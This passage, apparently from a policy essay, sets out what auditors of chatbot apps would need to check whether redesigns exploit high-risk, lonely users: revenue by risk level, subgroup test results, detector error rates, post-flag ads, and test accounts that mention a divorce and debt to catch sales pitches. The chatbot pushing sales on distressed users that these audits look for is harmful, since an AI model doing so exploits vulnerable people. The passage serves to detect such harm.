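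For that, auditors need revenue broken down by users' level of risk. Suppose the 1% of users at highest risk provide 4% of an app's income from paid messages before a redesign and 9% after it. This wouldn't prove exploitation, since lonely people may value the product more. But the company should have to explain the increase, and a regulator could order it to reverse the redesign while it did so. British researchers could measure how heavily gambling companies rely on their biggest customers only because they had account records from seven companies.

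Auditors would also need:

- the results of product tests for high-risk users separately, because an average can hide harm to 2% of people;
- the detector's error rates, measured on conversations that trained people have read;
- the ads, offers and notifications that users received in the days after a flag;
- the time between a flag and the company's response, and how users were doing a few months later.

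A company could make its figures look better by classifying fewer people as high-risk. Auditors should therefore classify a sample of accounts with their own method, under strict confidentiality, and compare the results. They could also open test accounts, tell the chatbot about a divorce and $9,000 of card debt, and record any sales pitches they receive.
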